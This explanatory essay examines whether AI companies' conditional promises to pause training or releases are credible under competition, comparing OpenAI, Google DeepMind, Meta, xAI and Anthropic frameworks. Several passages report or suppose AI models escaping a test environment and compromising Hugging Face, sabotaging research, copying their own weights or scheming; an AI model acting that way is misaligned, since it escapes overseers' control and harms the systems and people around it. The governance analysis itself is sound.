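# AI developers' promises to pause, and whether they hold under competition

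## What is a conditional pause commitment, and when is one credible?

A conditional pause commitment is an artificial intelligence (AI) company's promise to stop training or releasing its models if a stated condition is met. The usual condition is that a model's dangerous abilities exceed what the company's protections can handle. Several leading AI companies have made such promises since 2023, in policies that they wrote themselves and can rewrite. The main reason to doubt that they would keep these promises is that they made them while competing hard with one another.

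The relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains its own models. Elon Musk's xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, makes Grok. The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, grades companies' safety practices twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers these five companies along with Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China and Mistral from France.

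### From dangerous ability to halt

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for dangerous abilities and what protections each level of ability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. The five American developers above had each published one by then, but Mistral and the three Chinese developers are not on METR's list. Most of the twelve companies name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protections. Typical thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The protections, or safeguards, include filters on what users can get from a model, monitoring, training for safe behaviour, and security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make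 up a trained model.

A conditional pause commitment is an if-then rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to put them there. In the paper's worked example, the capability is coaching a malicious person who has no deep expertise, but perhaps $50,000 and six months, well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model, or even keep it. In practice, it would probably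 have to stop further development earlier, at the first warning signs.

The pause is a fallback, since the developer expects to have its safeguards ready and stops only if they are late. In December 2025, METR counted nine companies with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. Several companies have since retreated. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments.

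### Why the promise is hard to believe

A developer makes this promise when no model is near the threshold, so it gives up nothing by making it. The promise may even help the developer if it attracts careful employees or reassures legislators. The developer has to pause only once it has an unusually capable model, has already spent the money to build it, and has rivals close behind, so it would then give up more by pausing than at any earlier time.

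Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the standard treatment, gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it might declare that it will never pay for dams. But people expect that the government will want to protect houses once they are standing, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

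Their two-period model makes clear what goes wrong. A government picks policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does as a result. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public responds. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on the π₂ that they expect. By the second period x₁ lies in the past, and a government doing its best from there chooses π₂ so that

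∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government choosing both policies at the outset would also count the effect of π₂ on the public's earlier decision:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The two answers differ unless the added term is zero. For a pause commitment, π₂ is the decision to halt or continue, and x₁ is what others did because they expected a halt, such as an engineer taking a job, a legislator leaving the subject alone, or a rival making a similar promise. By the time the developer decides, it has already had the benefit of those choices, so that benefit no longer affects the decision.

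A developer can make a pause commitment in good faith and still break it. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model wants the same thing throughout and still departs from its plan, so a developer's sincerity when it makes the promise is weak evidence about what it will do later. A developer that believes its model could cause a catastrophe has a reason to stop whether or not it promised to. The commitment makes a difference when its condition has been met but the developer would otherwise prefer to continue. Competition probably makes such cases common. The Carnegie Endowment, though it favours if-then commitments, warned that voluntary ones should not be expected to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities.

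### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a person can gain by giving up some of his freedom to choose, provided that he cannot take it back and that others can see this. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as his limit achieves nothing, because the seller knows that he would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 really is his limit.

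An arrangement like this is a commitment device. It either removes a later choice, as a time lock on a bank vault does, or attaches a penalty to it, as the bet does. Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, adds manipulating risk as another way to make a commitment credible. Schelling also pointed out that the bet is weak because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Betting with many people helps, because buying them all out would be expensive.

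Some smokers have tried the same thing on themselves. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered smokers a savings account. For six months, clients could deposit money but not withdraw it, and they then took a urine test for nicotine. Clients who passed got their money back without interest, and the bank gave everyone else's balance to charity. Eleven percent of the smokers offered the account signed up, and on average they put about $11 at stake, roughly a fifth of a month's income. In a surprise test at twelve months, smokers who had been offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, of whom about 9 to 15 percent had quit.

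That is a sizeable effect for an anti-smoking treatment. But 66 percent of those who signed up failed to quit, even though the rules were clear and the bank enforced them. They had also deposited less money, and less often, than those who succeeded. The smokers chose their own stakes, so the less determined ones may have risked less. Either way, a commitment with clear, enforced rules can still fail if the penalty is small compared with the temptation.

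Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), the public summary of the award to Kydland and Prescott, notes that rules that are hard to change also leave a government less able to respond to surprises. To fight inflation, several countries therefore gave control of interest rates to independent central banks with a fixed objective, instead of adopting such rules. The banks could still adjust rates, but the politicians who felt the temptation no longer set them. AI developers face a sharper version of this trade-off because nobody knows which dangers the next model will bring.

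### Five tests of a promise to pause

The smokers' contract did well on most of the points that matter for a developer's promise. They come down to five questions.

1. Is the trigger clear? Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement, because once the moment arrives everyone involved may prefer to find that the limit is still some way off. The Carnegie Endowment's weapons example, with its sum of money and its percentage, is fairly clear. A remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is much less so. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as writing that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. Only Anthropic could know when that had happened.

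2. Can outsiders see whether a model has reached the trigger? Developers mostly run the tests themselves, and the results depend on effort: a model that looks harmless may do much better with different prompts or more tools. A developer for which a positive result means costly safeguards or a halt also has a reason not to find one. Anthropic itself gave this as a ground for changing its policy, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report.

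3. Can outsiders see whether the halt happened? Anyone can notice that a product has not appeared. Computation inside a data centre is another matter, and so is a delay, which has meaning only against a known schedule. Schelling mentions an American aid agency that promised in 1950 to give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had set no base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards. The same difficulty arises with the delay that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced for Anthropic's next training run: an outsider would need to know when the run would otherwise have begun.

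4. What does breaking the promise cost? The penalty may be money, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, and it has to exceed what the developer would gain by carrying on. Schelling observed that a company's "right" to be sued is really the power to make a promise, because without it nobody would risk a contract with the company. Reputation can also serve, but only where both the promise and the breach are public. It is the penalty that developers have mostly relied on, and it is hard to say in advance how large it would be.

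5. Who can change the terms? A smoker could not talk the bank into returning his deposit early. A developer can usually amend its own framework, and all twelve of the companies that METR compared provide for updates. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Revision is often sensible in a field this young. But Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow to change as well as simple, and suggested that new ones take effect only after two years. Few AI developers could plan that far ahead, though even a much shorter delay would stop a company from rewriting its promise in the week that it falls due.

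### Changed, broken or never firm

A developer can continue when people expected it to pause without breaking its promise. It breaks the promise if the condition is met while the terms still stand and it continues anyway. It changes its mind honestly if it learns something relevant to the promise, says so, and revises the terms before the condition is met. Sometimes the original terms already allowed the developer to continue, and readers mistook them for a firm promise.

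Time inconsistency makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer that abandons a pause commitment has honestly changed its mind. A developer that just finds pausing too burdensome will also have reasons to offer, and may believe them. It helps to ask whether the developer learned something it could not have foreseen, or is now facing sacrifices it always knew a pause would require.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It gave its reasons openly, chiefly that slowing down alone would let less careful developers take the lead. This looks like a change of mind, but in principle the promise had always depended on what rivals did. Williams and Freund, two researchers on AI governance, point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency.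 From the policy's second version on, it said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic still gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who took it that way, and how strong the promise ever was remains in dispute.

The footnote also weakens the case for a change of mind, because it proves that Anthropic had foreseen rivals who would not stop. The company could still have learned later how likely such rivals were, and how little regulation was coming to restrain them. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an open withdrawal to a promise that the company would not have kept. That is a reasonable view of the company's choice in 2026, but an open withdrawal does little to help anyone who had already relied on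 the promise.

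## What have developers promised about stopping?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul that the South Korean and British governments hosted. Each company promised to decide which severe risks it considered intolerable and to set thresholds for them. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). The pledge makes no exception for a company whose rivals do not stop, which makes it firmer on paper than most of what these companies have since written for themselves.

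Much depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. A company could set them very high. It could also count only the risk that its model adds to what other firms' models already make possible, in which case whether it has to stop would depend on its rivals' behaviour. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks containing their thresholds by February 2025. A month later, METR (2025) listed frameworks from ten of them, counting xAI's draft. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai still had none and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Outsiders therefore have little idea what would make either company stop.

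### The halt clauses in force

The leading American developers detail their promises about stopping in their own frameworks. The oldest current one is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April of that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026, and xAI (2026) put its latest framework into effect on 30 June. The table compares their clauses on halting and adds Anthropic's position since it rewrote its policy.

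| Company | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Do rivals' actions loosen the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches "Critical" ability before the company has specified adequate safeguards | Further development. Release stops earlier, at "High" ability, until safeguards suffice | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Yes. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires, on conditions |
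| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level and the remaining risk is unacceptable | Release, and high-risk internal use of models that speed up AI research. Training only if security is inadequate | An unnamed "governance function" | Yes. Rivals' models and security count in judging the risk |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical threshold and safeguards do not bring the risk down | Development and release | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | No express exception, but part of the trigger depends on what other models can do |
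| xAI | The company does not find the risks "acceptable" | Development, release and use | Nobody named | No express exception |
| Anthropic | No fixed trigger since February 2026. Its chief executive says it would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely | Not specified | The company | Yes. Less careful rivals were its chief reason for dropping the earlier commitment |

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, or AI self-improvement, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A written plan would probably not be enough to end the halt. Read literally,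 the clause only requires OpenAI to specify adequate safeguards, but another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

When OpenAI published these rules, it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. It had not done so by 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model Astra the first Critical rating, the most dangerous level on the company's scale, using the 2025 definition. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the company's view that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI broke no promise,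 because it had said only that it expected to update the rules, but it already considered them out of date when it rated Astra Critical.

Google DeepMind's framework is mainly about release. For abilities that people could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, the company requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment but "not internal deployment or further development". It is somewhat stricter about models that speed up AI research, which also need safeguards before high-risk use inside the company. Only the security of a model's weights can delay training, and even then Google DeepMind may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if this matches what others apply to similar models. In an earlier version, the company wrote that it might pause development until adequate safeguards were ready. The Future of Life Institute wants it to reverse this "backsliding on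 pause commitments".

Meta's rewrite is harder to judge. In the previous version, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta now promises to continue developing such a model only if it has put safeguards in place and checked that they reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. The two promises are logically close. The new version is also wider in some ways. A model previously reached a threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now it is enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the change, described the new text as more rigorous, while the Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the companies that weakened their pause pledges. Both views are partly right, because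 Meta covers more dangers than before but no longer uses the word "stop", and it promises to lock down the weights of a critical model only as far as is "commercially practicable".

xAI's promise covers the most activities, since the company will go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. It does not say who makes that judgement or what would count as unacceptable. Its list of possible responses consists of offering the model to fewer people, restricting some features, and assessing the risk again. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade overall and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". That assessment used evidence from before the June framework, but the new text does little to answer the criticism.

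In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has since replaced that document, and Microsoft expects to revise the new text significantly as well. In September 2026 Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to the trade magazine THE Journal, the draft requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. These requirements are useful, but they do not specify when Microsoft should stop building models, and the company has not yet used the draft in training.

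### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to lower its own required safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has built or released a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

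Fortune (2025) read the clause as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The text permits that, but only with safeguards better than the rival's. The clause could also indirectly shorten the promised halt in development. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, so a lower standard would end it sooner.

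The argument for the exception is sensible when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model gives it, so strict filters on one company's model achieve little if an equally capable model without filters is freely available. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If a rival's model escapes its developer's control, an escape by OpenAI's model is no less harmful. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. The company weighs the safeguards on other public models when it assesses misuse, but omits them from the corresponding list for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI's exception applies to all three of its areas, including AI self-improvement.

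OpenAI need only keep its standard somewhat above that of the least careful company that has reached the threshold, so that company's standard determines how far OpenAI could lower its own. The condition about overall risk is meant to keep standards from falling, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. It may also be difficult to confirm what a rival has done, because the framework covers rivals that have developed a dangerous system but not released it, and outsiders know little about unreleased models. OpenAI's public summary mentioned only rivals that release such a system.

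When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this step publicly, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of its rivals without invoking the exception.

The exception for rivals has probably survived. A separate document about OpenAI's legal duties, published in May 2026, still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). In September OpenAI applied that framework to Astra and justified its plan to release the model by the strength of its own safeguards, without pointing to any rival. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any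 frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. Such a rule would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a run is safe before continuing it. It is not yet clear whether the exception for rivals will apply there too.

### Who would stop, and on what condition

Company leaders have been readier to promise a halt together with others than a halt alone.

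Amodei has made the clearest statement about stopping alone. In a November 2026 essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that AI could be built safely, and this promise does not depend on what rivals do. But his argument about authoritarian states would still apply then, so the company would have to set aside one of its main reasons for continuing. In the same essay, he argued for slowing down, which he thinks is both possible and necessary.

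OpenAI has come close to a similar statement. In *Path to Astra* it wrote that its responsibility requires "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient", without mentioning competitors. Its 2018 charter made a much more unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level AI first. The charter's typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, a careless rival is a reason for OpenAI to relax its safety requirements. The charter's promise also depended on OpenAI deciding that a rival was careful enough to help, and it is hard to imagine it deciding that about any of its current competitors.

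In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would not publish a model's weights if the model's abilities changed qualitatively and publishing them seemed irresponsible. This promise is narrower than a promise to pause, because Meta could keep it while training the model further and selling access to it.

Most of the other statements depend on rivals stopping too. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, endorsed such an option. Altman had made a milder suggestion in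 February 2023, when he wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the computing power used to create new models grows.

The Future of Life Institute found that each of the three companies' proposed pauses would begin only if several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first. The proposals also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes. They therefore commit the companies to very little at present. The companies' leaders could all be sincere and still never have to stop, because each is waiting for the others. Their statements may still help a government trying to arrange a pause, since the companies could no longer easily object to the idea itself.

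Elon Musk has wanted a pause for longer than the others. In March 2023 he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked for a pause that included all the main developers and that outsiders could verify. His wish for a general pause may have been sincere, but he had already registered xAI by then. When he introduced the company to the public in July 2023, he said that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would build it himself.

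The 2023 letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree on one. Amodei now wants legislation too. His proposals include speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over all the work of improving AI, and rules for pacing, which means slowing the growth of abilities so that safeguards can keep up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports pacing through joint action by developers, combined with government measures that change developers' incentives and help with monitoring, but it leaves concrete proposals for later.

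A company that supports a legal limit is in effect promising to halt once the law requires it to, which it would have to do anyway. Its conduct while legislators are deciding is therefore better evidence of its intentions. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It concluded that such statements are an unreliable guide to how safely the companies behave.

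### How the promises do on the five tests

OpenAI has the clearest triggers. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that a model brings about a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Google DeepMind has a comparable level for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but gives no figure. xAI's term, "acceptable", is vaguer still. Even OpenAI's numbers don't determine the outcome alone, because the company bases its final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. It concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, but did not decide that it was until 1 September.

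Outsiders mostly depend on the companies to tell them that a model has reached a trigger. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a release calls for deeper testing. Google DeepMind only "aims" to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company has not reduced. OpenAI disclosed more than its framework required when it announced Astra's rating before releasing the model, which let outsiders ask what it had done about its promise to halt development.

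It is harder to tell whether a developer has halted. OpenAI's duty to publish test results applies to major deployments. Meta has promised to publish a report with each release, and to give the authorities summaries of the risks of internal use "as appropriate". Under these rules, a company could halt a training run, or fail to halt one, without having to publish anything. This matters most for OpenAI, Meta and xAI, whose promises extend to development.

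None of the four frameworks sets a penalty for the company that breaks it. OpenAI lets employees report suspected violations and promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but it would have to take that action against itself. California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to frontier developers' safety practices, so damage to reputation is no longer the only sanction, though it still is for what leaders say in essays and interviews.

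The companies can also change the terms of their promises. Google DeepMind expects its framework to "evolve substantially", and xAI expects significant changes to its own. Meta removed the sentence about stopping development by issuing a new version of its framework. The Seoul pledge is harder to change than the others because sixteen companies signed it and none of them can rewrite it alone. But each company sets its thresholds in its own framework, so it can still change the point at which the pledge would require it to stop.

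## Is it harder to stop training than to withhold a release?

Google DeepMind's promise to halt mostly covers model releases, while OpenAI, Meta and xAI also promise to halt development. Whether the wider promise is harder to keep depends on which part of development stops, because a developer can stop one part and continue the rest.

Developers first train a new model on a very large body of data (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing software. They plan a few very large training runs and try out ideas in many smaller experiments. Employees then start using the model in their own work, which is called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stage lasts for weeks or months before any public release. The developer may then offer the model to selected customers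 (a limited release) or to everyone (a general release).

A company can be selling one model, using a better one internally and pretraining a third at the same time, so if it halts any one of these activities, it still has plenty of work for its staff and chips.

| What stops | What the developer loses | What outsiders can observe | How easily it restarts | Danger removed or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
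| Pretraining | An early start on the next model. The chips can do other work | Almost nothing | Easily, but the next model may stay behind schedule | All the dangers of a more capable model arrive later |
| Reinforcement learning | Progress on a model that may be close to sale | Almost nothing until a launch slips | Easily, once the training systems are secure | Harmful actions by the model during training |
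| The largest planned run | The biggest single gain in ability | Nothing, unless the developer has announced the run | Easily | A large jump in ability before safeguards are ready |
| Smaller experiments | Knowledge that would improve later models | Nothing | Easily, but the findings come late | Little at first. Later progress slows |
| Internal deployment | The model's help with programming and research | Nothing, though employees notice | At once | Harmful actions by the model inside the company, and faster work on its successor |
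| Limited release | Some revenue, and early users' reactions | Selected customers notice | At once | Misuse by those customers, or by anyone who gets in through them |
| General release | Most of the model's revenue | Everyone who was expecting the model notices | At once | Misuse by the public |

### What a training halt achieves

A halt to pretraining takes effect before the dangerous model exists, so there are no weights to steal. Anthropic gave a similar reason for delaying its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January, saying it wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended.

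The effect on overall progress may still be small. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have a mathematical model of AI development. In it, a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days if other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company might lose a good part of its lead over its rivals while dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon as before.

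Halting reinforcement learning addresses a more immediate danger, because at this stage the model often has tools and can run code, so it can do damage long before anyone buys it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model was involved. OpenAI had already counted its largest reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work, because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

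A company could restart a paused training run in moments, but if it paused for a good reason, it has to wait until the problem is fixed. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its suspended work item by item to decide what could safely resume. In mid-August, a significant share of the work involving its Astra model was still on hold until more secure systems were ready.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned run for longer than the rest, and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. This is sensible if the danger grows with ability, but small runs can also teach a company how to get more out of the large one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal for waiting periods, warns that delaying training creates an "overhang", because methods keep improving in the meantime and ability makes a bigger jump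 when training resumes. A developer could avoid much of this by stopping its smaller experiments too, but it would lose much of what its researchers would have learned, and outsiders could not tell that it had stopped.

### Why a release hold is usually easier to keep

A developer that withholds a finished model can still sell it later, and its employees can use it now. Fudan University, summarising an Anthropic document, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its internal software, and that engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, as the summary acknowledges, but a model this useful to its maker is valuable even without customers. The developer may also be able to do research on some of the chips that would have served customers.

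*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because a company's decisions about internal use determine which products exist later and how soon. Withholding a release can therefore leave the next model on schedule, or even bring it forward.

Breaking a release hold is also public, since the company has to put the model on sale. A company that secretly resumed training could expect trouble only if an employee talked. Damage to reputation is therefore a stronger penalty for breaking a release hold, at least when the public knows that the model exists, which it often does not. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it, and during that time outsiders could not have known whether the company was withholding anything.

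A training halt can be as hard for outsiders to see as a withheld release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks, but the halt was already over. A halt that rivals learn about only afterward may still make the company's own work safer, but it can't encourage them to stop at the same time.

### The dangers that remain during a release hold

Withholding a release is a good way to prevent misuse by customers, because nobody outside the company can ask the model for help with a cyberattack unless they get access to it some other way. Amodei gave misuse as the reason when Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. He said the company's classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models.

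A limited release makes that easier. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic opened it to selected partners. The group only used the model, but a thief who copied the weights could run it without any of the company's filters. That risk exists as soon as the weights do, and withholding a release does not reduce it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that unreleased models are among the things a company's adversaries most want to steal.

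Withholding a release also doesn't stop a model from acting harmfully inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a model could sabotage AI research or copy its own weights to outside computers, and that tests before release come too late to catch this. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before anyone uses the results, and METR wants the same for developers of powerful AI. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it wrote that unauthorised actions by a model are a danger during internal development as well as after release.

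*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that release holds make things worse by widening the gap between the models the public knows and those companies use internally, which leaves society less able to understand what is coming and respond to it. The essay adds that by the time a company is about to release an AI capable of seizing power, it will probably be too late to intervene. This is a strong objection to relying on release holds to stop an AI from seizing power. It is much weaker against withholding a model because its filters are bad, since the danger in that case comes from giving the public early access.

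A developer has to restrict internal deployment itself to reduce the dangers inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that safety frameworks explicitly cover internal deployment and include tests for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) before employees start using the model. Anthropic has delayed one model's full internal deployment while it improved its monitoring. OpenAI's second training halt of 2026 seems to have covered internal use too, since KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed both training and internal use in October.

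Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though employees may use it for other work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Still, 37 days is much more than the few days that Lifland expects from the six-week pretraining delay, though the two figures measure different milestones.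 One likely reason is that the wait would apply to each new frontier model, while the pretraining delay happens once.

Outsiders would find an internal halt very hard to check. annawang suggests that the developer give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, then wait a fixed number of days before using them for anything except safety testing. The fingerprint would prove when the wait began, but the auditor would still have to make sure that nobody used the model early. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish summaries of what their internal models can do, how employees use them, and what safeguards and rules apply, which would at least tell the public that the models exist. Companies would give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted third parties.

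### When a release hold costs more

Withholding a release can still cost a company more than stopping training. By the time a model is finished, the company has paid for its training, and each week without sales costs it revenue it could have had immediately. Selling the model later may not make up for this loss. If rivals are only a few months behind, a hold of two or three months could use up most of the time in which the model would have been the best on the market.

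Delaying a run that has not begun costs much less at first. The company keeps selling its current models and can use the chips for other work. Any lost sales are months away, and by then better methods or more chips may make up part of the delay. When OpenAI announced its August halt, Altman said the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the halt would affect later releases (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai).

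A developer can also easily present an ordinary gap between training runs as a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the company were using its statement as cover to race ahead, someone would blow the whistle. There is no evidence that the delay is a sham, and employees would probably notice if it were. But outsiders can't rule it out, just as Liu's readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had stopped for safety or because a run was going badly.

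Stopping all training would almost certainly be harder than withholding one model, because it would delay every later model too. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a halt on that scale. Postponing a single future training run is probably easier than withholding a finished model that customers are waiting to buy. A promise to halt "development" could mean either stopping all training or postponing one run.

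### How to read an announcement

A company can therefore truthfully announce a pause while most of its progress continues. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting some releases and OpenAI was pausing some work, but neither was stopping. OpenAI's announcement that month described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. It did not mention halting pretraining.

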